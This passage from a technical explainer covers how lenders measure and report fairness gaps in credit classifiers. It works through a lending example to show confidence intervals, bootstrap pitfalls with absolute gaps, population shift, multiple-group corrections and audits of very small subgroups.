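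The same thing happens more slowly when a team measures the gap on the test set, adjusts a threshold and measures again. After a few rounds, the test set becomes a second fitting set. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by using the fitting set to pick their best model.

A lender comparing many finished rules can choose a rule on one dataset and report its violation on a separate one. Alternatively, it can divide the accepted chance of error by the number of rules, as Li and colleagues do with their threshold pairs. With 20 rules and an overall error chance of 5%, each rule would have to pass a test with an error chance of 0.25%. Such a test needs a larger sample, and most rules would fail it on 1,000 applicants even if their true gap were zero.

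### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same population as the sample used to fit the thresholds. Lenders fit thresholds on past loans, so this assumption can fail when the economy changes. Whether the thresholds stay fair then depends on what changed and on which fairness constraint the lender chose.

A change in group sizes alone does not affect fairness, because each group's rates stay the same. But it can leave the rule less accurate than it could be, because the best common TPR depends on group sizes.

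Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where each group's base rate changes but its repayers still look like earlier repayers and its defaulters like earlier defaulters. Each group's TPR and FPR then stay the same, so a rule that met equal opportunity or equalized odds still does. Demographic parity can fail, because a group's approval rate also depends on its base rate.

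The lender's demographic parity rule approves 60% of each group. If group B's base rate falls from 37% to 27%, its approval rate falls to 55.4%, which creates a gap of 0.046. If group A's base rate also falls by 10 points, the gap is only 0.002. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a rule that is better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change unless the groups' changes happen to cancel in this way.

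The rule still satisfies equal opportunity after group B's base rate falls, but it makes many more bad loans to that group. A score of 0.4 in group B now means a 30% chance of repayment, and the share of group B's borrowers who repay drops from 57% to 45%.

In their simulation, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every size of shift, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. They built the shifts to fit their assumption, so this confirms the formulas but cannot show how often real changes follow them. They also offer a repair for demographic parity, which estimates the new base rates from the scores of recent applicants and refits the thresholds. It does not need new outcomes, which in lending can take two years to arrive. In one simulated shift, the repair reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Simply equalising approval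 rates among the new applicants reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.023.

Real changes, such as a recession, can also alter who repays within a group. Some people with good records lose their jobs, and the old features no longer describe repayers in the same way. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked a credit model's race gaps over several test years, including a simulated recession. The demographic parity gap ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.01 to 0.08. The largest swings came in the recession years, when employment became more important to the predictions. The equal opportunity gap should have been the steadier of the two if only base rates had changed.

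Ehyaei and colleagues propose an audit for changes of this kind that looks for the largest gap the rule could have in any population within a set distance of the sample. Their distance lets people's features change but holds the proportions of groups and outcomes fixed, so the audit does not cover a shift in base rates. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) instead aims to train a classifier whose behaviour stays stable when the make-up of the groups changes, without knowing the new population in advance.

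Most lenders will have to watch for changes after launch. Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the demographic parity gap exceeds 0.11 in each period and raises an alert once the total passes 0.1, so small excesses can trigger an alert over time. Of 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine within two periods of launch, because their thresholds had never brought the gap below 0.1 on new people. It flagged another five models seven or eight periods into a simulated shift that undid 60% of each model's correction, and it never flagged the remaining seven. Because the simulated shift was the same fraction for every model, these counts measure how quickly the monitor reacts but don't estimate how fast fairness decays in use.

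## How is a confidence interval for a violation computed?

After choosing a rule, the lender measures the remaining gap on a test set. Suppose it tests its equal opportunity rule on 5,000 applicants with known outcomes, 4,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The rule approves 1,790 of the 2,200 people in group A who repay and 292 of the 370 in group B. The TPRs are 0.814 and 0.789, so the gap, A minus B, is 0.024.

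### The standard error of a gap

The variance of a group's measured TPR is the square of its standard error, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of repayers. The two groups contain different people, which makes the errors in their TPRs independent. When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add. The lender does not know the true rates, so it uses the observed ones:

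standard error = √(0.814 × 0.186/2,200 + 0.789 × 0.211/370) = 0.023

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.020 to 0.069. Statisticians call this a Wald interval.

The n for each group is the number of people whom the rate describes. For a TPR, that means only the people with a positive outcome. A lender that used all 4,000 and 1,000 applicants would get a standard error of 0.014, which is far too small. If it used 5,000 for both groups, the interval would run from 0.009 to 0.040, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the data rule out a gap of zero. The same test set therefore measures different rates with different precision:

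| Rate | Who counts | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | All applicants | 2,400 of 4,000 | 532 of 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.034 to 0.102 |
| TPR | Repayers | 1,790 of 2,200 | 292 of 370 | 0.024 | −0.020 to 0.069 |
| FPR | Defaulters | 610 of 1,800 | 240 of 630 | −0.042 | −0.086 to 0.002 |

Group B's 370 repayers account for 87% of the variance of the estimated TPR gap. Doubling their number would cut the standard error to 0.017, while doubling the number of repayers in group A would cut it only to 0.022.

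Measuring the same people again does not raise n either. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* tested AI models on the same exam questions three times, but used the number of questions as n for its intervals because the extra runs only measured the same questions again.

The Wald interval assumes the estimated gap is roughly normally distributed, which holds in large samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the gap in approval rates. The paper uses the formula only when each group has at least 30 people approved and 30 refused, and switches to a Bayesian method below that. The smallest count behind the lender's TPR gap is the 78 repayers refused in group B, so the formula is reasonable here. Groups with a count below 30 need the methods in the next section.

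### Ratios

The four-fifths rule uses a ratio of approval rates, which needs its own confidence interval. The lender approves 53.2% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of 0.887. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so its sampling errors are skewed. The sampling errors of its logarithm are more symmetric. Swapping the groups inverts the ratio but only changes the sign of its logarithm.

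A small error in a rate p changes its logarithm by about the error divided by p. The variance of the logarithm is therefore about p(1 − p)/n divided by p², which simplifies to 1/x − 1/n, where x is the number of people approved. Adding the two groups gives

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/532 − 1/1,000 + 1/2,400 − 1/4,000) = 0.032

The lender adds and subtracts 1.96 of these standard errors from ln 0.887 and exponentiates the results, which is the same as multiplying and dividing the ratio by 1.065. The interval is 0.832 to 0.945, and it extends slightly further above the estimate than below it.

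This method is known as the Katz log interval. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* finds that, like the Wald interval, it performs poorly unless the sample is large. The logarithm is undefined if the lender approved nobody in one group. In that case, analysts add a small number to the counts, and *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* compares several ways of doing so.

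### Score-based intervals

The Wald interval estimates its standard error from the observed rate, which works badly when that rate is close to 0 or 1. If the lender approved all 20 repayers in a small sample, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, even though the true approval rate would still be uncertain.

Wilson's interval for a single rate avoids this. It contains every candidate true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. For the lender, it gives 0.797 to 0.829 in group A and 0.745 to 0.828 in group B.

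The statistician Robert Newcombe combined two Wilson intervals into one for a difference. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* uses the same construction for the TPR minus the FPR. With l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits, the interval for the gap d = p_A − p_B is

lower limit = d − √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²)

upper limit = d + √((u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²)

The lower limit combines how far group A's Wilson interval extends below its observed TPR with how far group B's extends above its observed TPR. The upper limit combines how far group A's extends above with how far group B's extends below. For the lender, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.072. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the Wald interval's because group B's Wilson interval extends further below its observed TPR than above it.

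Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly on samples of 5 to 50 people. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that his method came closer than the simple ones to the stated coverage, which is the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value. The choice matters less in larger samples. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of antibiotic trials designed to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The median interval was 13.0 percentage points wide with the Wald method and 13.6 with Newcombe's. Of 216 comparisons, 170 met their margin by the Wald method and 165 by Newcombe's.

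There is little reason to report the Wald interval, since the alternatives take almost no computation. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical software, describes the Wald method for differences as "not recommended" and lists packages that offer other methods.

### The bootstrap

Formulas exist for simple gaps, but a lender might want an interval for a quantity that has no convenient formula. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling of the test set. For the TPR gap it works like this:

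1. Keep the classifier and its thresholds fixed.
2. Draw 2,200 people at random from group A's 2,200 repayers in the test set, putting each person back before the next draw. Some people appear several times and others not at all. Draw 370 from group B's repayers in the same way.
3. Calculate the TPR gap in the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000, and sort the resulting gaps.
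5. Report the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The method assumes that resampled gaps vary around the observed gap much as observed gaps vary around the true one. The interval in step 5 is the percentile interval. If the estimate is d and the percentile interval runs from L to U, the basic interval reflects those endpoints about d and runs from 2d − U to 2d − L. The two intervals have the same width, but their positions differ when the resampled gaps are skewed.

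Resampling separately within each combination of group and outcome keeps the number of repayers in each group fixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) does this for its approval ratios and equalized odds gaps, with 500 resamples. That is few for a 95% interval, because only about 12 resamples lie beyond each end. The lender's confidence limits would shift by about 0.003 between bootstrap runs with 500 resamples, and by about 0.0006 with 10,000.

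For the lender's TPR gap, the percentile bootstrap interval differs from the Wald interval by less than 0.001. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the two intervals coincide in theory and in practice for moderate and large groups, so bootstrapping those groups takes more computing time without improving accuracy.

The bootstrap also doesn't help where the Wald interval fails, because a resample can only repeat values already in the data. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of adjusting a model that predicts which students will complete their courses at a college in Ontario. One category had only 42 students in the test set. After one of the adjustments, every successful student in that category had a favourable prediction, so the bootstrap interval for the TPR ran from 1.00 to 1.00.

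### Why the signed gap comes first

The violation is the absolute value of a gap, and bootstrapping it directly gives an unreliable confidence interval when the true gap is near zero, which is where a lender hopes it will be after fitting the thresholds.

If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will by chance be positive in some samples and negative in others, and it will average zero. The absolute gap is never negative, so its average is above zero. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculated the size of this bias for two groups with the same true rate of 0.5. The measured absolute gap averages 2.0 percentage points with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, and 8.9 points with 25 and 100. If the lender's true gap were zero, its test set would show an absolute gap of about 1.7 points on average.

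Bootstrapping inflates the absolute gap again in every resample. Nearly all the resampled absolute gaps are above zero, so the lower limit is too. For the lender, the percentile interval for the absolute gap runs from 0.001 to 0.069, which excludes zero, although zero is well inside the interval for the signed gap. For a perfectly fair rule, the interval would almost always exclude the true violation, which is zero.

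The lender should therefore compute the interval for the signed gap and then convert it. If the signed interval includes zero, the interval for the violation runs from zero to the larger absolute value of the two limits. The lender's converted interval runs from 0 to 0.069. If the signed interval excludes zero, the lender takes the absolute values of both limits and puts the smaller first. Whenever the signed interval contains the true gap, the converted interval contains the true violation, so its coverage is at least as high.

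Equalized odds has two signed gaps, and its violation is the larger of them in absolute value. If each gap has a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true gap can be up to 10%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the lender can use 97.5% intervals, which extend 2.24 standard errors on either side of the estimate. These run from −0.027 to 0.075 for the TPR gap and from −0.092 to 0.008 for the FPR gap. The measured violation is 0.042, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.092.

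The problem also affects comparisons between two violations, for example when a lender reports how much its new thresholds reduced the gap. Ceross and Zhu studied audits that compare an updated model with the original on the same people. In one simulation, the original model had no true gap and the updated one had a gap of 5 points. The audit covered ten periods, each with 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. Chance inflated the original model's measured gap by 2.0 points but hardly changed the updated model's, so the measured increase averaged 3.05 points instead of 5.

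Averaging over ten periods narrowed the intervals without removing this bias. In 2,000 simulated audits, percentile intervals meant to have 95% coverage contained the true increase only 12% of the time, and basic intervals 69% of the time. But switching from percentile to basic intervals doesn't always help. In another set of simulations with a drifting population, it lowered coverage from 92.2% to 84.6%. A lender that wants to show an improvement is safer reporting the signed gap before and after, each with its own interval.

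### Empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988, measures how much the data would have to be reweighted to produce a given gap. Unlike the Wald interval, it doesn't need a formula for the standard error, and unlike the bootstrap, it doesn't need thousands of resamples.

Each record in the test set starts with the same weight, 1/n. To test whether the true gap could be 0.05, the method looks for new weights that make the weighted gap exactly 0.05 while staying as close as possible to equal. It measures closeness by multiplying all the weights together, since equal weights give the largest product. If w₁ to wₙ are the best weights, the test statistic is

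−2 · log(n·w₁ × n·w₂ × … × n·wₙ)

The statistic is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. If the candidate gap is the true one, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of them. The 95% interval therefore contains every candidate gap with a statistic of at most 3.84. The data determine the interval's shape, so it can extend farther in one direction than the other. For the lender's TPR gap, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.071, almost the same as Newcombe's.

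Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, adapted the method to audits that cover several groups at once. They measure how far each group's average result is from a target, such as the average for everyone. They also use a faster variant, which measures the distance between the weights and equal weights by squared differences and has an exact formula. In simulations they compared both with an earlier bootstrap method for audits. The table gives the results for 2,000 records. Coverage should be 95%, and the times are for the whole simulation:

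| Groups | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0%, 16.5 min | 94.8%, 0.5 min | 94.7%, 0.3 sec |
| 5 | 92.9%, 20.4 min | 94.8%, 3.7 min | 94.1%, 0.8 sec |
| 10 | 93.3%, 22.6 min | 94.1%, 16.3 min | 91.3%, 1.1 sec |

The bootstrap's coverage for two groups was still only 89.9% with 8,000 records, so more data did not fix the shortfall. The faster variant of empirical likelihood reached 94.9% for ten groups at that size. Plain empirical likelihood slows down as groups are added. With ten groups and only 400 records, it took 5.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the bootstrap.

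These simulations measured squared prediction errors, not TPR gaps, and used a bootstrap designed to cover all groups at once, so they don't show that the simple bootstrap above would do badly on the lender's data, where it agrees with the formulas. Speed matters most to an auditor who checks thousands of groups. The bootstrap took about half a second for each simulated dataset, which is fast enough for a lender with one gap to report.

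### Rules that toss coins

The lender's rule decides at random for people in group B who score 0.4, so the count of 292 approvals depends partly on the random draws in this test. The lender knows everyone's approval probability, so it can remove that noise by averaging the repayers' probabilities instead of counting each repayer as 1 or 0. The probability is 1 for scores of 0.6 and above, 0.773 for a score of 0.4, and 0 for a score of 0.1.

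This average estimates the same TPR, because a person with an approval probability of 0.773 gets a loan 77.3% of the time. It varies less from one test set to another. A coin toss with probability a has a variance of a(1 − a), and this comes on top of the variance of the probabilities themselves. Among group B's repayers in the lender's population, the tosses contribute 0.057 and the probabilities 0.092, which together make 0.149. Group A has no coin tosses, so its variance is 0.149 either way. Without the tosses, the standard error of the gap is

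√(0.149/2,200 + 0.092/370) = 0.018

With the tosses it would be 0.022 at the same true rates. The lender would need to test 49% more applicants to get the same precision without averaging. It should still report how it got the estimate, because averaging changes the estimated gap as well as the interval, and a lender that computed the estimate both ways could report the one it preferred.

Tossing the coins many times for the same 370 people and averaging the results would approach the same answer. The repetitions should not be counted as new people, just as repeated runs of an exam do not add questions. The standard error has to come from the differences between people.

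### Using people whose outcomes are unknown

Lenders have many more recent applicants than applicants with known outcomes. The applicants without known outcomes can still narrow the interval, because their scores can be used to estimate how scores are distributed in each group. The smaller set with known outcomes is then needed only to estimate the link between scores and outcomes. Statisticians call this semi-supervised inference.

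Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a version for fairness audits. For the TPR it has three steps:

1. On the labelled records, fit a model for each group that predicts the outcome from the score, the decision and any other useful information.
2. Use the model to give everyone in the unlabelled set a probability of a positive outcome.
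3. Add up these probabilities for the people with a favourable decision, and divide by the total for everyone in the group.

Labelled people add to the error of this estimate only through the differences between their outcomes and the model's predictions, not through the outcomes themselves as in the ordinary estimate. Better predictions therefore give narrower intervals. The lender has 5,000 labelled applicants, a very large unlabelled set and the score as its only predictor. Gao and Gronsbell's formula gives it a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.018 for the ordinary estimate.

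A wrong model can give a wrong gap. Gao and Gronsbell avoid this by always including the decision among the predictors. The fitting then forces the model's errors to average out among people with a favourable decision and among people without one, so in large samples the estimate is right even if the model is wrong. They compared their method with an earlier one that assumes a particular relationship between scores and outcomes. When that assumption was false, the earlier method's 95% intervals for the TPR gap covered the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled records, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value.

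They also used 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the method reduced the variance of the TPR and FPR gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which makes the intervals about a quarter narrower. They still found no statistically significant gap.

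The method assumes that the labelled records are a random sample of all the records. In the hospital, researchers can choose at random which summaries to label. A lender normally learns the outcomes only of the people it approved, who differ from the people it refused, and no number of unlabelled applicants would make up for the missing outcomes. To use the method as it stands, the lender would need to learn the outcomes of a random sample of applicants, for example by lending to a few regardless of their scores.

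### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals describe one finished classifier. They show how much the measured gap would vary if the lender tested the same scoring model and thresholds on other people from the same population. McConvey and colleagues state this for their bootstrap, which held every fitted parameter fixed. Ceross and Zhu also held their models fixed.

Refitting the thresholds on 5,000 new applicants would also change the true gap, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Testing on another 5,000 adds error with a standard deviation of 0.022 if the lender counts decisions made by coin toss. Over many repetitions of the whole process, the measured gap would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.028, but the reported standard error covers only the error from testing.

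Random choices in training add more variation. Neural networks start from random weights and see their examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured this variation in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case allegedly violates, with and without a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. They repeated the training with five seeds and tested every model on the same 1,000 cases.

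With one seed, the penalty seemed to improve the F1 score by about 0.014. Over all five seeds, it lowered the score by 0.014 on average, and the model without the penalty scored higher on four of the five.

For the model without the penalty, the equalized odds gap by gender averaged 0.216 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.039. The test cases were the same for every seed, so all of this variation came from training. A bootstrap interval for one model doesn't include this variation, while the standard deviation across seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling test cases.

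El Kacemi and colleagues also bootstrapped the change in the demographic parity gap for each seed, using 10,000 resamples of the test cases, for the seven articles with enough cases. On average, 5.6 of the seven intervals for gender and 5.8 of the seven for ethnicity included zero. The few that excluded zero were not consistent across seeds in either the article or the direction of the change. A reader who saw only one seed could have taken such an interval as evidence that the penalty worked.

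The gap sizes are less reliable than the comparison. The study inferred the groups from words in the text, and only 69 of the 1,000 test cases contained none of its gender terms. It also averaged absolute gaps, and chance makes these larger in a group that small.

Training randomness is not always this large. McConvey and colleagues repeated one of their adjustments, which trains a logistic regression, with 20 seeds. Nearly every group's rates stayed the same, and the largest change was 0.005 in an FPR. The seed may also matter little for a lender with a simple scorecard, but the lender can only find out by retraining.

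The test-set interval is the right one for the gap of a single deployed classifier, which is what an applicant faces. A lender that wants to claim its method keeps gaps small each time it retrains has to repeat the training, threshold fitting and testing, then report the interval for each repetition and how the results vary between repetitions.

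## What changes when there are many groups or very small ones?

So far the lender has compared only two groups. Real audits usually cover more, because a rule can look acceptable for women and for group B and still treat women in group B badly. Researchers call such combinations intersectional groups, and their number grows quickly as attributes are added. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024) count 2,592 of them from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. With that many groups, the lender's 5,000 test applicants would average fewer than two per group.

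Splitting the lender's two groups by just sex and four age bands makes 16 subgroups. If the repayers in the test set divide evenly, each of group B's eight subgroups has about 46 of the group's 370, and each of group A's eight has 275.

### The largest gap grows with the number of groups

With more than two groups, the violation is the highest group rate minus the lowest. Ceross and Zhu calculated that chance inflates the absolute gap even between two groups. The inflation grows with the number of groups, because the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates lie further apart. If every group has a true TPR of 0.8 and 100 repayers in the test set, the true violation is zero, but the expected measured violation is about 0.045 with two groups, 0.08 with four and 0.11 with eight. For the lender's 16 groups, with their unequal sizes, it is about 0.17, more than three times a tolerance of 0.05,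 even if the rule is perfectly fair.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of group differences, including the highest rate minus the lowest, their ratio, and the variance of the rates, overstate the true differences. The size of the error depends on the number and size of the groups, which also distorts comparisons between attributes. For example, a model can seem less fair by language than by age only because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

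On average, the variance of the groups' measured rates exceeds the variance of their true rates by the average squared standard error, so the analyst subtracts that amount. For example, suppose four groups with 100 repayers each have measured true positive rates of 0.84, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.76. The variance of these rates is 0.00133 and the average squared standard error is 0.00159. The corrected variance is slightly negative, so the method treats it as zero. Although the largest gap is 0.08, the data show no sign of a real difference.

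Bootstrapping brings the bias back, because each resample adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original correction in each resample. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all groups truly had the same rate, 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero with no correction or one, but contained it more than 99% of the time with the double correction. When the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, coverage was 10–15% without correction, 60–68% with one correction and 93–95% with two.

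The correction also changed the result on the Adult census data, where the smallest of eight age bands held 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

However, the variance can be small even when the violation is large. If one group out of 40 has a TPR 0.2 below all the others, the violation is 0.2 but the standard deviation of the rates is only 0.03. An auditor who reports only the corrected variance could miss the group that most needs attention.

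### Intervals that hold for every group at once

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of samples. The lender's 16 groups contain different people, so their errors are independent, and at least one of the 16 intervals misses in 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, of samples. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all 16 contain their true values in 95% of samples.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get confidence intervals that all hold at once. It divides the accepted chance of error by the number of intervals. This works however the errors are related, because the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 16 intervals and a 5% overall chance of error, each interval may miss in 0.31% of samples, so it extends 2.95 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

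The lender used 97.5% intervals for its two equalized odds gaps, which is a Bonferroni correction for two intervals. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, point out that this correction makes the intervals barely wider than necessary, because the two gaps come from different people. Repayers determine one and defaulters the other, so the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%, just under the 5% that the correction allows. With 16 groups there are 32 rates, and the same correction extends each interval 3.16 standard errors on either side of its estimate.

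Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when groups overlap. An auditor might check all women, women in group B, and young women in group B. The errors in these estimates tend to go in the same direction, so the chance of at least one miss is well below the sum. Cherian and Candès take account of the overlap by bootstrapping the whole set of gaps at once, where each gap is the difference between a group's rate and a target, such as the overall rate:

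1. Resample the whole test set, with replacement.
2. For every group, calculate how far the gap in the resample is from the observed gap, and divide by a scale that is larger for smaller groups.
3. Keep only the largest of these scaled errors.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that 95% of the largest errors stay below.
5. Multiply this value by each group's scale to get that group's margin of error.

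Without the scale, the smallest group's large sampling error would set the margin for every group. For most groups the scale is proportional to the standard error. For groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, it grows faster than the standard error as the group shrinks, which keeps the bootstrap stable but makes their margins wider than the standard formula would give. The guarantee holds in large samples. In three simulations with a target coverage of 90%, actual coverage was between 81.5% and 84% with 100 records and between 88% and 91% with 1,600.

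These intervals compare each group with the overall rate, so even if they show that every group is within 0.03 of it, two groups could still differ by up to 0.06.

### Bounding the gaps and flagging groups

Cherian and Candès separate two tasks for an auditor. The first is to bound the gaps, for example to show that no group's TPR is more than 0.05 below average. A single wrong bound could let a badly treated group pass the audit, so they limit the chance that any bound is wrong. The second is to flag groups that probably exceed the tolerance. A false flag usually leads only to a closer look, so they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong.

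The auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate across groups. The auditor computes a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 16 groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the cutoff is 0.1 × 1/16 for the smallest, 0.1 × 2/16 for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is below its cutoff and flags that group and all those before it.

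An audit of 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data used the procedure to look for groups with a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race or sex. Earlier analyses had found a higher false positive rate among African-American defendants, and the audit traced that disparity mainly to the younger ones.

Small groups are hard to flag with any procedure. One of the lender's subgroups has 46 repayers, and about 37 of them would be approved at the overall TPR of 0.81. With a tolerance of 0.05, a test of this subgroup alone at the 5% level flags it only if 29 or fewer are approved. A Bonferroni correction for 16 groups lowers that limit to 26. If the subgroup's true TPR is 0.71, which is twice the tolerance below the overall rate, the lender flags it about 15% of the time without the correction and 3%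 of the time with it.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) extend their empirical likelihood method with separate tests for formal findings and early warnings. For a formal finding, the auditor computes a one-sided lower confidence bound for the gap and declares a violation only if the bound is above the tolerance. In large samples, a gap exactly at the tolerance leads to a false finding 5% of the time, and smaller gaps almost never do. The early-warning tests produce more false alarms near the tolerance but miss fewer real violations. For groups that do not overlap, an auditor can combine the formal test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

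### When a cell is empty

All these methods need a standard error or a bootstrap that works, and very small groups often have neither. Problems start when a cell, the number of people in a group who received a particular decision, is zero. If a group has no refusals, the Wald and bootstrap intervals for its rate both have zero width, as with the 42 students in Ontario.

Ferrara and colleagues give an extreme case from the Adult data, where one test set had only two girls under 18 in the race category "other". The Wald and bootstrap intervals for the gap in favourable prediction rates between these girls and everyone else both ran from −0.204 to −0.192. Both intervals are narrow because they include the small uncertainty in everyone else's rate but none in the rate for the two girls.

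When any of the four cells (approved and refused, inside the group and outside it) holds fewer than 30 people, their method uses Bayesian inference instead of the Wald test. It starts from a prior distribution over the unknown shares and updates it with the data:

1. Start with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every possible division of the population among the four cells.
2. Add one to each of the four counts. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of four shares is, given the data.
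3. Draw many sets of shares from this distribution and calculate the gap for each.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the gaps. The result is a 95% credible interval, and the test finds a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

For equal opportunity, the method counts only people with a positive outcome. Suppose one of the lender's subgroups has 12 repayers, all approved, while the TPR among other repayers is 0.81. If the subgroup's true TPR were also 0.81, all 12 would still be approved 8% of the time. The Wald interval for the gap runs from 0.175 to 0.205, which makes the subgroup's advantage look clear, but the Bayesian interval, from about −0.06 to 0.19, includes zero.

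The cutoff of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results hardly depend on it. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the method found 1,159 violations with a cutoff of 1, 1,118 with 5 and 1,097 with 20 or 30, and the count barely changed from there up to a cutoff of 1,000. The prior matters much more in the smallest groups. For a group of two girls, the upper limit of the interval was 0.488 with the flat prior and between 0.000 and 0.037 with four priors based on the training data. For a group of 210 people, all the priors gave nearly identical intervals. The method also tests one group at a time, so auditors who use it on many groups still have to correct for the number of tests.

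### How small is too small?

Below a certain size, no result could establish a disparity. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit and calculate it from the share of people refused overall. In a group of 10, the test can detect a disadvantage only if at least six members are refused when the overall share is 30%, or at least nine when it is 50%. When the overall share is 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 all of them must be refused. The figure of 35 matches a simple calculation. If a group of that size has the same 90% refusal rate as everyone else, the chance that all its members are refused is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

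The smallest subgroup in which a gap can be detected depends on the gap's direction. The lender refuses only 19% of its repayers, so a few refusals in a tiny subgroup can be enough to show a disadvantage. To show an advantage, the subgroup would need at least 17 repayers, even if the lender approved all of them.

These limits describe the most extreme results possible, and detecting a moderate gap takes much more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a TPR of 0.71 and one of 0.81, the lender would need about 130 repayers in the subgroup, nearly three times the 46 it has.

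### Do these tests leave small groups unprotected?

An auditor who presumes a rule is fair until the data show otherwise is least likely to detect unfairness to small groups, which are often the groups that the constraint is meant to protect. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for groups that have faced discrimination. They criticise an earlier proposal by Michael Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, even the largest possible gap would then pass for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

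A statistical test avoids that fault because its result depends on the number of people in the data and the standard is the same for every group. But the conclusion still depends on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues compare an optimist, who assumes each group's rate is at the upper limit of its confidence interval, with a pessimist, who assumes it is at the lower limit. Suppose the lender approves 32 of the 46 repayers in a subgroup, a TPR of 0.70. With the paper's one-sided 95% limits, the optimist assumes a TPR of 0.81, equal to the overall rate, and the pessimist assumes 0.58. With ten times as many repayers and the same TPR, the figures would be 0.73 and 0.66. Because more data would lower the optimist's estimate, a lender judged by that estimate has a reason not to collect them.

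They tested whether this happens in practice by training models on increasing shares of standard fairness datasets. The optimistic figure tended to rise because models trained on more data also performed better. This is only partly reassuring for thresholds fitted to a finished model, because extra test records make the measurement more precise without improving the model.

One reply to the objection is to borrow information from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used samples of 5,000 diabetes patients in 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Analysts usually drop such groups or merge them into "other".

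Empirical Bayes, one of the methods they compared, pools by moving each group's measured rate towards the average, and further when the measurement is noisier. The weight on the group's own rate is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups and σ is the group's standard error. If τ is 0.05, the lender's subgroup with 32 approvals among 46 repayers has a weight of 0.43, so its estimated TPR is 0.76 instead of the measured 0.70. With ten times as many repayers, the weight would be 0.88 and the estimate 0.71.

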